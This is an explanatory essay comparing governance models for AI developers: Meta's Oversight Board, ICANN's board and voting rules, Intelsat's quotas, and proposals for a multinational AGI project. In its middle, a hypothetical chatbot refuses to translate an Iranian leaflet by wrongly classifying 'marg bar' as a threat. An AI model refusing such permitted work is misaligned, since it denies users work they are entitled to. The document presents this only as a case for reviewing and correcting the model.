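Two members of the board, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, want AI companies to copy it. Yoshino teaches constitutional law at New York University, and Lemos is a Brazilian lawyer who helped write his country's Internet Bill of Rights. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (July 2026), they accept that legislation is necessary but think it moves too slowly for AI.

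Under some proposals for multinational oversight of AI companies, each company would set up an independent body that decides specific questions and publishes its reasons. Members would come from different parts of the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and could be removed only for cause. The company could not withdraw its funding. Some of the body's decisions would be binding and others advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both. The body would also need a standard that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law or a constitution the company has committed to in advance.

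Anthropic is their main example of a company that should do more. They praise its Long-Term Benefit Trust but object to the trust's one-year terms and its secrecy. Anthropic's stock market filing has since made public some of what was secret. They also cite a fellow board member, Suzanne Nossel, who has pointed out that nothing enforces the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude.

Yoshino and Lemos, who disclose that they are board members, have an interest in the model. Their board pays its members, and its only funder may leave after 2028. Platformer reported that one option under discussion was for the trust to create a new entity that would do similar work for other technology companies. In December 2025 Carozza described talks with AI companies as "really preliminary", according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing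 additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, reported that such work would require changes to the board's governing documents and that Meta had not moved forward with them. An AI company that accepted the proposal might therefore become a client. The proposal may still be right, but this interest is a reason to check the claim that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations, which Yoshino and Lemos attribute to the board's own count.

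Their proposal also goes further than Meta's Oversight Board, on which it is modeled. They argue that AI's "architectural decisions" demand at least as much accountability as Meta's decisions about content, but Meta never gave its board binding power over anything like architecture. The board can order Meta to restore a cartoon, but it can only advise on the algorithm that determines how many people see it. No other social media company has accepted even that much oversight in five years.

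### Which AI decisions could such a body hear?

Reviews of account bans would transfer most easily to AI companies. If Anthropic bans a user in Jakarta, a panel can compare her conduct with the published usage policy, and the company can restore the account within minutes. Meta's board issued its first ruling on permanent bans in June 2026, calling for a fair appeals process and clear information for users, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

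A board that picks a few dozen important cases could not settle every such dispute. *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* (Chu, 2026) compares Meta's board with the out-of-court bodies that the European Union has certified to handle disputes with online platforms. These bodies cannot issue binding decisions, but they can deal with far more users than the board can. An AI company could use bodies like these for routine appeals and save its global board for cases that test a rule.

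A chatbot's answers are harder to review. Suppose a chatbot refuses to translate an Iranian leaflet because it classifies "marg bar" as a threat. Ordering it to translate that leaflet would achieve little, because it might refuse the next one. The panel would have to rule that the company's published principles allow such translations, and give the company perhaps 60 days to change the model and publish test results in Persian. This change would have to be part of the binding decision, rather than a recommendation as it would be at Meta, because otherwise the user would win her case and see no difference in the chatbot's answers.

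Such a body could also hear disputes over access. When Indian payment companies asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos, the body could have decided whether Anthropic was applying a consistent rule. Thirty days for a ruling would have been tolerable, but a six-month procedure could have used up the whole head start that Mythos offered. If a company planned to withdraw a model on which a hospital depends, the body could order the company to keep the model running until the ruling.

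Government requests may be the most promising subject for an international body. At the board's urging, Meta now tells users when it has removed their posts at a government's request and names the government, unless the law forbids it. A similar body could require OpenAI to disclose that the US government had asked it to delay a model, and to explain why it agreed. As with foreign directors, this would work for requests but not for lawful orders.

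Appeals work much less well for the release of a dangerous model than for a post. Meta can take down a post after a ruling, even if some harm has already happened. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, though it cannot undo an attack already carried out with the model's help. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or a thief copies them, no one can recall every copy, so an appeal after the release would come too late.

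A body that ruled on model releases would have to act before each release and be able to order a delay. Because a mistaken release of weights is permanent, while a mistaken delay usually lasts weeks, there is good reason to let the body stop a release while it deliberates. But delay can also do harm, for example to a bank in Mumbai that could have used the model to find its own flaws first. The members would need secret test results and technical staff who could interpret them, and Meta's board has relied on the company for much of what it knows. Export controls might keep some foreign members from seeing the results.

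The panel's members would also lack a good external standard. Human rights law offers much guidance on whether a government or a platform may silence a protester, but almost none on how much help with a biological weapon makes a model too dangerous to release. The panel would have to rely on the developer's own safety thresholds, which the developer could lower before the next case unless its agreement with the body required the members' consent.

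## ICANN, the internet body with regional limits on its board

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, or ICANN, is a nonprofit in Los Angeles that coordinates the names and numbers computers use to find one another online. Its board must include at least one director from each of five world regions and no more than five from any one region. Meta's Oversight Board has a similar minimum but no maximum.

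### One list for the whole internet

When someone types "wikipedia.org" into a browser, a computer looks up who runs .org in the root zone, a list of more than 1,400 endings such as .org, .com and .br. Nearly everyone relies on the same list. If people used conflicting lists, the same address could take a reader in Brazil and a reader in Japan to different websites.

ICANN decides which new domain endings to add and which organisations run them. It also gives large blocks of numerical addresses to five regional registries, which pass them on to internet providers. Its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) forbid it to regulate online content outside this mission. The companies that run and sell domain names provide most of its money through fees, which come to well under a dollar a year for a typical name.

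ICANN is a California nonprofit largely because Jon Postel, who used to do this work, was a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. He kept the lists for years under research contracts with the US government. By the late 1990s domain names had become valuable, and other countries disliked depending on an American contractor. In 1998 the US Commerce Department called for a private nonprofit to take over, with its headquarters in the United States and a board from around the world. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (1998) put its main office in Los Angeles County, where Postel worked.

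### Sixteen votes and five regions

ICANN's board has 16 voting directors and four liaisons, who can attend and speak but not vote.

| Who chooses | Voting seats |
|---|---|
| Nominating committee | 8 |
| Regional address registries | 2 |
| Managers of country endings, such as .uk | 2 |
| Generic-names group: companies that run or sell endings such as .com, with business and noncommercial users | 2 |
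| Individual internet users, through regional associations | 1 |
| ICANN's president, who sits automatically | 1 |

The nominating committee consists mostly of delegates from the same groups, including seven from the generic-names group and five, each from a different region, from the individual users' committee. It can defy the board. In 2025 it effectively dismissed the board's vice-chair, and the chair criticised it publicly (Murphy 2026, *Harper replaces Deutsch on ICANN board*). Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and no outside committee judges them in this way.

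The five regions are Africa, Europe, North America, Latin America with the Caribbean, and Asia with Australia and the Pacific. The president does not count towards the limits, so a region can hold at most a third of the other 15 seats. Two regions could therefore fill ten seats and leave Africa and Latin America with one each. In 2022 the nominating committee replaced two African directors with two from the Asia-Pacific region, leaving one African director with a vote, according to Domain Incite's *Correction*. The rules do not depend on population, although Africa has roughly four times as many people as the United States and Canada together.

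ICANN's limit of five directors per region blocked North American candidates in early 2025. The board already had three North Americans: Sarah Deutsch, and two whom ICANN (2024) had listed under that region, Tripti Sinha and Miriam Sapiro. When the nominating committee opened applications for three seats that January, people from any region could apply. Then the country-code managers elected Byron Holland, a Canadian, and the generic-names group elected Greg DiBiase, an American. This brought North America to five, and the committee had to reject its remaining candidates from the region, as Murphy (2025) reported in *NomCom confirms Americans rejected from ICANN board*.

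An engineer in Toronto who applied in January would have been ineligible by March, however good she was. If she also had a Portuguese passport, she could have reapplied as a European. In August, ICANN (2025) announced that the three seats had gone to candidates from Asia-Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The regional maximum therefore changed who joined the board, but only after North Americans had taken a third of the seats.

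Under a second rule, two directors nominated by the same supporting organisation (the address registries, the country-code managers or the generic-names group) may not come from the same region. This can work against the regions that need help most. When the address registries sought candidates in late 2024, AFRINIC (2024), the African registry, warned its members about the restriction because Alan Barrett, a South African, already held the registries' other seat. A second African was apparently ineligible, even though Africa was far below its maximum of five directors.

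A board member's assigned region may also not match their citizenship or where they live. A candidate with two citizenships chooses which one counts, and one who has lived for more than five years in a country without being its citizen can choose that country instead. Niel Harper, whom the nominating committee picked to replace Deutsch in October 2026, counts towards Latin America and the Caribbean. He was born in Barbados, but lives in Berlin and runs a consultancy in Estonia.

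These directors serve in a personal capacity and do not take instructions from their regions. They owe their duty to ICANN rather than to whoever nominated them, and government officials cannot serve. Directors must also be able to work in English, which excludes many people regardless of their region.

### How many votes it takes to reject governments' advice

Governments have a separate body, the Governmental Advisory Committee. Any national government can join and appoint one official. The committee sends a non-voting liaison to the board.

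When the committee gives ordinary advice, the board must consider it and explain any decision not to follow it. If no government formally objects to the advice, it counts as consensus advice, and the board can reject it only with 60% of the vote. The board must then try in good faith to find a solution that both sides accept. If they cannot find one, the board can proceed with its decision and publishes its reasons.

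Rejecting the advice requires votes from at least 60% of the directors at the meeting. If all 16 attend, that is ten votes, so seven directors can block a rejection. When every seat is full, a meeting needs only nine directors, and if only nine attend, six votes are enough to reject the advice.

| Directors present | Simple majority (the old rule) | 60% (the current rule) | Two thirds (proposed in 2014) |
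|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Before 2016, ICANN's board could set aside governments' advice by simple majority, as CircleID's *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Board Not to Adopt the Proposed Amendment* (2014) explained. ICANN then proposed raising the threshold to two-thirds, which a critic in CircleID's *Radical Shift of Power Proposed at ICANN* (2014) called a "governmental veto" that would turn ICANN into a regulatory agency. The change was small for the amount of argument it caused. At a full meeting, the proposal would have required two more votes than before, and the eventual compromise required one more.

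The definition of consensus probably matters more than the percentage. Noncommercial users worried that governments might switch to majority voting and force the board to negotiate over advice that many governments opposed, according to NCUC's *Recommendation #11*. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 11* (2016), part of the reform plan written by ICANN's community, therefore defined consensus as general agreement without formal objection. Any single government, whether the United States or Tuvalu, can remove the 60% protection by objecting.

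BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* argues that governments have no legal veto, but that the work required to reject their advice can influence the board before it votes. That seems right, because a director who has to find nine allies, write a justification and then negotiate with dozens of governments has good reason to look for a compromise first.

### Removing a director or rejecting a budget

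Someone also has to be able to overrule the board. At ICANN, that power belongs to the Empowered Community, a legal association of five members with one vote each: the three supporting organisations, the individual users' committee and the Governmental Advisory Committee.

An internet user who thinks a director chosen by the nominating committee is neglecting her job can petition the users' committee to remove her. The committee has 21 days to accept or reject the petition and must first invite the director to discuss it. If it accepts, at least one of the other four members must support the petition within a week. ICANN then holds a public forum, normally within 21 days, and the five members have another 21 days to decide. The director loses her seat if at least three members support removal and no more than one objects. The process takes about ten weeks.

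A director nominated by one of the groups is easier to remove, because that group can dismiss her by a three-quarters majority after a forum and a comment period. Removing the whole board, except the president, requires support from four of the five members and, again, no more than one objection.

Rejecting a budget also takes four members. Two abstentions would therefore prevent a rejection, though they would not prevent the director's removal in the example. After a rejection, ICANN runs on a temporary "caretaker" budget until the board passes one that is not rejected. This keeps the root zone working during the dispute and makes rejection a threat the Empowered Community could carry out.

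Governments lose their vote when the other members challenge a board decision based on the governments' own consensus advice. The challenge then needs the support of only three of the remaining four members where the rules normally require four. Without this exception, governments could persuade the board to act and then help protect its decision from challenge.

The Empowered Community can enforce these powers in court. Before taking a seat, every director except the president also signs a resignation letter that takes effect if the community removes her, so she cannot stay on by disputing the decision.

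In practice, the Empowered Community has not blocked any change to the bylaws since 2016, according to ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook* (2025), a discussion draft. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) lists four of the five members as approving changes to two articles in July 2026. The governments' committee is not on the list. Domain Incite calls the Empowered Community's approval of new directors "pretty much just a rubber-stamp". In 2022 the community apparently approved two newcomers knowing little more than their names and regions.

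An unused veto may still affect what the board proposes. In 2024 ICANN abandoned a proposed bylaw change after the proposal won little support in public comments, so nobody needed to veto it. But a challenge takes ten weeks of procedure and needs support from several quite different groups, which would discourage most challenges, including some good ones.

### What the United States gave up in 2016

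Until 2016 the US government supervised the root zone through a contract with ICANN. When Brazil wanted to change the technical details of .br, ICANN checked the request, the Commerce Department authorised it, and the American company Verisign edited the root zone. The department normally approved such requests, but the contract gave it influence over much else. In 2012 the department rejected ICANN's first bid for a new contract and made ICANN apply again.

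Foreign governments had complained about this for years, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 made the arrangement harder to defend. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, but it ruled out any replacement led by governments. ICANN's groups spent two years designing an acceptable replacement. The contract expired at the end of September 2016, and the Empowered Community and the 60% rule took effect on 1 October. The department no longer approved changes to the root zone or chose who maintained it.

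Senator Ted Cruz led the opposition in Congress, arguing that the change would help authoritarian governments censor the internet. Donald Trump's presidential campaign also opposed it. Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it the day before it happened. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, had objected to the proposed two-thirds rule as a threat to ICANN's independence. France, however, complained that the new design sidelined governments while private companies kept their influence.

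Cruz's prediction has not come true. Governments can still censor the internet within their own borders, but the end of the contract gave them no new power to remove websites elsewhere. When Ukraine asked ICANN in 2022 to revoke Russia's .ru ending after the invasion, ICANN refused, saying it had to remain neutral.

The United States kept its ordinary legal authority over ICANN when it gave up the contract. ICANN is still a California corporation, and the Empowered Community is a nonprofit association formed under California law. American courts can hear cases against ICANN, and American sanctions apply to it. In 2016, shortly before the contract ended, a US appeals court considered whether people with legal judgments against Iran could seize the .ir domain. The court protected .ir because of the harm a seizure could do to others who relied on the system, but Iranians had no part in choosing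 the court.

State officials also have influence over ICANN. In 2020, California's attorney general urged it to block a private equity firm from buying the nonprofit that runs .org, a domain that charities in many countries depend on. ICANN rejected the sale about two weeks later. Many of those charities welcomed the decision, though few had any say in California's elections. The same attorney general's office helped negotiate OpenAI's restructuring. A federal order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could presumably bind ICANN too, despite its international board.

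### The fight over .amazon

In 2012 the retailer Amazon applied to run a new web address ending, .amazon. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a river and a rainforest they share with several neighbours, and that a company with exclusive control could keep it from people who wanted to use it for conservation, tourism or local culture.

Brazil and Peru turned to the Governmental Advisory Committee. The United States could have blocked a consensus by objecting, but in July 2013 it said it would stay neutral, and the committee advised ICANN to reject the application. ICANN did so in May 2014, under the old rule that let a simple majority overrule governments. Up to this point, government advice had worked as Brazil and Peru hoped. Objections from Argentina and Chile also led the clothing company Patagonia to withdraw its application for .patagonia.

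Amazon then asked for an independent review, and in July 2017 a panel of three arbitrators ruled in its favour by two to one. The panel found that ICANN's board had relied on the governments' advice without deciding for itself whether a good public policy reason supported it, and told the board to reconsider the applications.

Two years of negotiation followed. The eight countries of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization wanted a share in governing the .amazon domain. Amazon offered to block up to 1,500 names of cultural importance to the region and to let each country use one address for noncommercial purposes. In May 2019 ICANN's board found the proposal acceptable, although the countries had not agreed to it, and the domain went live the next year.

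Brazil's government regretted the decision and said it did not take proper account of the public interest that eight governments had identified. From Brazil's point of view, those governments had used the official procedure and won at first, but still lost to one company. Amazon could answer that "amazon" was not on the lists of place names protected by the application rules, and that it had used the name for its business since the 1990s. Its defenders can add that no applicant should lose merely because governments dislike its choice of name. BTW Media also treats the dispute as a warning about deferring to governments without examining the merits.

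The governments gained the power to delay and bargain, but not the shared control they wanted. They delayed Amazon, one of the world's richest companies, for seven years and obtained protections that it probably would not have offered otherwise. The 60% rule would have made little difference in 2014, because the board followed the governments' advice anyway, then lost for giving inadequate reasons.

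The regional seats seem to have mattered less. The board had Latin American directors throughout the dispute, but they owed their duty to ICANN and could not simply vote for Brazil's position. They may have explained the region's concerns to colleagues, which would be useful but hard to measure. Indigenous people in the Amazon had no seat of their own in either body and had to rely on governments that some of them were in conflict with.

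### What AI companies could copy

ICANN's authority depends on the root zone, the shared list of top-level domains. The company that runs .shop has to accept ICANN's contract, because .shop names would stop working for nearly everyone if the domain were removed from that list. AI models such as Claude and ChatGPT work without being listed in a shared registry, so a developer could refuse an international body's demand for a costly safety test and still sell its model to the customers of a competitor that had agreed.

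Governments could create a similar dependence by letting cloud companies run only models that the body had registered. The body's power would then come from those governments, and a country with enough chips of its own could ignore it. AI developers also rely on secrecy to compete, whereas ICANN normally has to publish its board's resolutions within two business days. Seven years to settle a dispute, though tolerable for a domain name, would be far too long for an AI model that may be obsolete within a year.

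Some parts of AI are more like the root zone. Developers might benefit from common identifiers for AI agents or a single format for reporting dangerous incidents, because these become more useful as more companies adopt them. An ICANN-style body could manage both without deciding who may train a model. Konstantinos Komaitis's proposal for a network of AI institutions is also modeled on the internet.

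An AI developer could adopt regional limits for its own board, though they might change less than expected. ICANN lets no region hold more than a third of the seats, not counting the president's. Anthropic's board has seven seats, so if its chief executive did not count, each region could hold at most two of the other six. Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi and Reed Hastings would put North America one over the limit, if all three count as North American. Vas Narasimhan, who runs a company in Switzerland, could probably count as European, and Chris Liddell could count for Asia and the Pacific if he has kept his New Zealand citizenship. By replacing one North American and filling the seat that was vacant in October, Anthropic could add an African and a Latin American and meet every regional requirement. India would still have nobody on the board, despite its many users, because Liddell would fill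 the seat for its region.

ICANN's rules on choosing and removing directors would be more useful to copy. Outside groups nominate 15 of its 16 directors, and the directors' advance letters of resignation let those groups enforce their power of removal. If national science academies filled a seat on Anthropic's trust, they could hold such a letter from their nominee, so the other trustees could not keep her in office against the academies' wishes. If the trust agreement also gave the academies the right to fill the seat again, the other trustees could not choose her replacement themselves when her term ended.

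A veto over the budget would be much harder to transfer to an AI developer. ICANN has no shareholders, and its temporary budget only has to keep an existing service running. A developer that had to operate on last year's budget for ten weeks could lose its place in the queue for chips, and its investors would probably refuse to fund it on those terms. They would more easily accept a veto limited to one item, such as a cut in spending on safety research.

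## Intelsat and proposals for a jointly owned AI developer

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, was owned by its members, unlike ICANN, which has no owners. The members paid for the satellites and had votes roughly in proportion to how much they used them. Several writers on AI want governments to own an AI developer together, and Intelsat is the precedent with the most generous terms for the leading country.

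### An American company and its partners

In September 1961 President Kennedy told the United Nations that the United States would propose a global system of communications satellites. His government wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union, which was ahead in rockets but behind in communications satellites. His government also wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, the American telephone company, which had announced its own satellite plans in 1960. AT&T's design needed expensive ground stations, and the company had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation, and use this history to support a proposal about AI.

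Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, in 1962. Half of its shares went to the public and half to telecommunications companies, and they sold out on the first day (COMSAT, 1978). The US president appointed three of its 15 directors, and the government gave it instructions on matters that involved foreign policy.

The US government first thought Comsat could make a separate deal with each country. Pelton, who worked at Comsat in the 1960s, writes in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (2025) that the Europeans negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. The Americans kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks because they expected both to want one vote per country. They brought in Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance Europe.

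Two linked agreements opened for signature in August 1964. Governments signed one, and the organisations that would own and use the satellites signed the other. Most of these organisations were state telephone services, such as Britain's Post Office. Comsat signed for the United States.

Comsat also managed the system for all its owners. It proposed the satellites and the budget, chose contractors and ran operations, under the supervision of a committee of the owners. According to Pelton, one of Comsat's vice-presidents chaired that committee. A similar arrangement for AI would have OpenAI build models for a group of countries, cast the American votes on the group's board and supply the chairman. The other members had some protection because the committee had to approve Comsat's pay as manager and any contract above $500,000.

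The arrangement worked quickly. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, launched in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel. By 1969 the network reached every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The price of a call from New York to London fell from $12 before Early Bird to $5 or less by 1978.

### Who could outvote the United States in 1964

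Each owner had a quota, a percentage that set its share of costs, ownership, returns and votes. The members expected to spend $200 million, so a 1% quota would cost $2 million. Negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those between California and Hawaii, which raised the United States' quota.

The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States a 61.0% share (Forethought's figure of 60.1% seems to be a slip). Britain had 8.4%, France and Germany 6.1% each, and Europe as a whole 30.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%.

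The United States could pass an ordinary decision alone, because it needed only a majority of the votes cast, but other members with at least 8.5 points between them had to attend the meeting. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the price of using the satellites, needed 12.5 points more than the largest member held, or 73.5 points in 1964. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 for some of these decisions, such as contracts and launches for the first satellites.

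| Members in favour | Votes | Ordinary decision (all attending) | Important decision | Same, after 60 days, where the lower threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia, Japan | 69.5 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain, Germany | 75.5 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

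The United States therefore had a veto over everything. The others could block an important decision only by withholding more than 26.5 of their 39 points. Britain, France and Germany had 20.6 together, so they needed support from most of the rest of Europe. If Italy and Switzerland sided with the Americans, Canada, Australia and Japan, the remaining European countries fell a fraction of a point short of blocking a decision. Even a united Europe could only delay a launch contract for 60 days, because the three non-European allies had exactly the 8.5 points that the United States needed after that.

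New members weakened Europe's position because existing members' quotas shrank to make room for them, up to a total of 17% for all newcomers. At that limit, the United States would have held 50.6%, still a majority, and Europe 25.3%. The newcomers alone could then have supplied the 12.5 extra points. Europe lost its guaranteed ability to block decisions much sooner, once newcomers held about 4.4%, because they and the three non-European allies could then outvote it by siding with the United States.

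In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This may mean that the Americans took their partners' wishes seriously, or that the partners saw little point in voting against them.

### The end of the American veto

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The 1964 agreement committed its parties to negotiate a permanent one, and all sides expected the American lead in technology to narrow by then. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973.

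Intelsat tied investment to actual use. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) gave the example of a member with a 3% quota that accounted for 4% of the traffic and would buy another 1% of the investment. A country that came to rely on the satellites would pay more and gain votes without having to ask the other members for them.

The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) divided power among three bodies. Governments met in an assembly and the owners in a separate meeting. In both, each member had one vote and substantive decisions required a two-thirds majority. The assembly could amend the treaty. A board of about 20 governors ran the business, with votes based mainly on each member's international traffic. Small users could share a governor, and up to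 five extra seats were available for groups of at least five members from the same region, however little they used the system.

No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors together holding two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes.

Suppose a board has 20 governors and one country accounts for half of all traffic. The cap cuts its vote to 40%, and the other 19 governors share the excess equally, gaining about half a percentage point each. To pass a decision, the country needs three more governors with at least 26.7% of the votes between them. It also cannot block a decision alone. The other 19 governors have only 60% of the votes, less than the required two thirds, but the alternative rule lets any 17 governors pass a decision. The country can block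 if three governors join it, however small their votes, because only 16 then remain.

Under the 1964 rules, the same country could have blocked any decision alone. The change is modest, since a superpower can usually find three allies, but it does require the superpower to persuade other countries.

Comsat also lost its position as manager. The agreement gave it a contract for six more years, after which Intelsat's own staff took over the work under a director general.

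### How the United States lost interest

By the 1980s Intelsat had a profitable near-monopoly, and American companies wanted part of the business. In 1983 Orion asked for permission to run its own satellites over the North Atlantic. In a memo, John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and now chief justice, called the application potentially "the first breach" in Intelsat's position (Roberts (1983), *Letter to Craig Fuller Requesting Meeting*). The US government soon began to encourage such competitors. PanAmSat launched the first privately owned rival in 1988, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic.

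Intelsat's managers came to think that governments made joint decisions too slowly for this market. Its rivals complained that it was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Both groups eventually favoured privatisation, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by the investigative arm of the US Congress. Forethought adds that rich countries had less reason to support the organisation after the Cold War. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same price for the same service, so when competition pushed prices down on busy routes, poor countries paid less too.

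In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a new company in Bermuda, and its members received shares in proportion to their investment. The US Congress had put pressure on the process by making the new company's licences to serve American customers depend on the terms of the privatisation, and the European Commission warned that this might break trade rules. An intergovernmental body remained to protect countries that might otherwise go without service.

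By then the American share had fallen well below the 61% it held in 1964. The interim agreement kept it from dropping below about 51%, and from 1973 the United States could cast at most 40% of the board's votes. Its investment share was 19% in 1996, according to an earlier GAO report, and 21.8% on the day of the transfer. The second-largest owner that day, with 5.4%, was a company from India, which had no quota in 1964. Tying shares to use can therefore move influence towards countries that start with none, though here it took 37 years and the influence ended with the organisation.

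### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill drafts a treaty for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls his design for the project a best guess and expects many of its details to be wrong.

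The founders would be nine countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan matters even more, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model without the project's permission. Inspectors of some kind would be needed to check that they complied.

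| Holder | Share of equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders | 15% | Yes |
| All countries that follow the rules | 10% | Not clear for non-members |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% | Countries only |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include the choice of company, the principles the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and whether to publish its weights. If the United States had 52% of the votes, it would need another 14.7 percentage points, and the other eight founders would have 15 between them.

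However, equity that companies buy carries no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity could vote. If the project counted votes as a share of that 77%, the United States' 52% would give it 67.5% of the votes, enough to make major decisions alone. The project would sell the 23% in stages, so the same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought any of it. If non-members' equity also carried no votes, the American share of the votes would be even higher.

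As a safeguard against this, MacAskill's main text also requires two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. Any four can therefore block one, so Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea could together stop a deployment. But the draft treaty at the end omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that rule, the allies could pay for 15% of the project and still be unable to block a major decision.

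Countries outside the project that followed its rules would get a share of the profits, paid access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Of the 10% of the project set aside for them, half would be divided equally among countries and half by population. India would get just under 1% of the project and Malawi about 0.04%. Board seats would go to countries with more than 1% of the investment, so India, which has the most ChatGPT users, would have to invest to get one. MacAskill admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep one nation from deciding everything.

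The proposal offers most countries money rather than representation. The payments could be very large if AGI did most of the world's work, and might well be worth more to a farmer in Malawi than a vote. But she would depend on the members to keep paying after they had become far more powerful than her government.

### An exclusive laboratory, or one vote each

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 paper by Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis, proposes a consortium that would run the only advanced AI laboratory, while a moratorium barred everyone else from advanced AI development. Its members would keep the laboratory highly secure, put safety ahead of speed and share the benefits fairly among themselves. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as a model that reads X-rays.

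Forethought also wants something close to a monopoly, so the two proposals differ mainly in who does the work and who is in charge. Forethought would keep the existing companies as contractors and give the United States most of the votes. MAGIC would take advanced development away from the companies, and it is meant to be a collective project that no single country dominates. This makes it more attractive to people outside the United States. But Hausenloy and his co-authors expressly set aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible, and it would need the consent of the countries that would have to give up the most.

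The physics laboratory CERN has a simpler rule, which gives each of its roughly 25 member states one vote in its council. Members contribute according to national income, and Germany pays about a fifth of the total. If the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal adopted the same rule, the United States might pay more than half the cost but have only one of the nine votes, and any five of the other countries could outvote it.

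Rich countries tolerate this at CERN because the laboratory publishes its results and nobody expects them to yield profits or weapons. A frontier AI laboratory could not safely publish everything, and its members would care a great deal about who used the models first. The CERN rule suits a public laboratory that does safety research or builds scientific tools better than it suits a monopoly on AGI.

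European governments have mostly pursued that more limited version. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a plan for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, to a CERN for AI. The gigafactories are to be partnerships between governments and companies, and researchers and businesses would be able to use their computing power. In November 2025 the Commission started a €107 million pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute that pools computing power, data and researchers for science. Neither is a jointly governed developer of frontier models, but both could strengthen Europe's position in later negotiations by giving it chips and research expertise that it could withhold.

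### Power, theft and delay

A single project would concentrate power that several companies now share. MacAskill gives this as one of his main reasons for doubting that his proposal is better than well-regulated private development. The greatest danger is that the American government seizes the project once it has built AGI. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the rest in other founding countries.

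MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of all the founding countries switches that can shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the models' weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. These safeguards might fail, and the voting rules would then matter much less. A government that controls a building can disconnect a switch. Weights also have to be readable somewhere while a model runs, so encryption protects a stored model better than one in use, unless the chips are secure against their owner. MacAskill says only that the project should do this if it is technically feasible.

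*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests more ordinary precautions. The project would have its own auditors, a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe separately from the people who manage it, and plans for responding to stolen weights or an attempt by insiders to take power. Separate auditors would help allies notice a seizure early, but noticing it would not be enough to stop it.

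The risk of theft is harder to assess. Including more countries means more officials and engineers whom a spy could recruit, but one well-guarded project might be easier to defend than half a dozen companies with different standards. Forethought's proposal limits the founders mainly to countries that the United States already trusts with secrets, and it offers other countries a share of the benefits so that they have less reason to steal. The offer might satisfy Brazil but probably not China, which would be asked to stop training frontier models in exchange for a minor stake in an American-led monopoly.

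Intelsat's history supports the objection about delay best, since slow decisions were one reason its managers wanted to privatise it. It moved faster in its early years. Members founded it within two years of the American law, and the 60-day rule kept contract disputes short. Intelsat also gave contracts to the best bidder. Under the 1964 agreement, it spread work among members' industries only when bids were about equal, so it avoided paying for a worse satellite to please a government.

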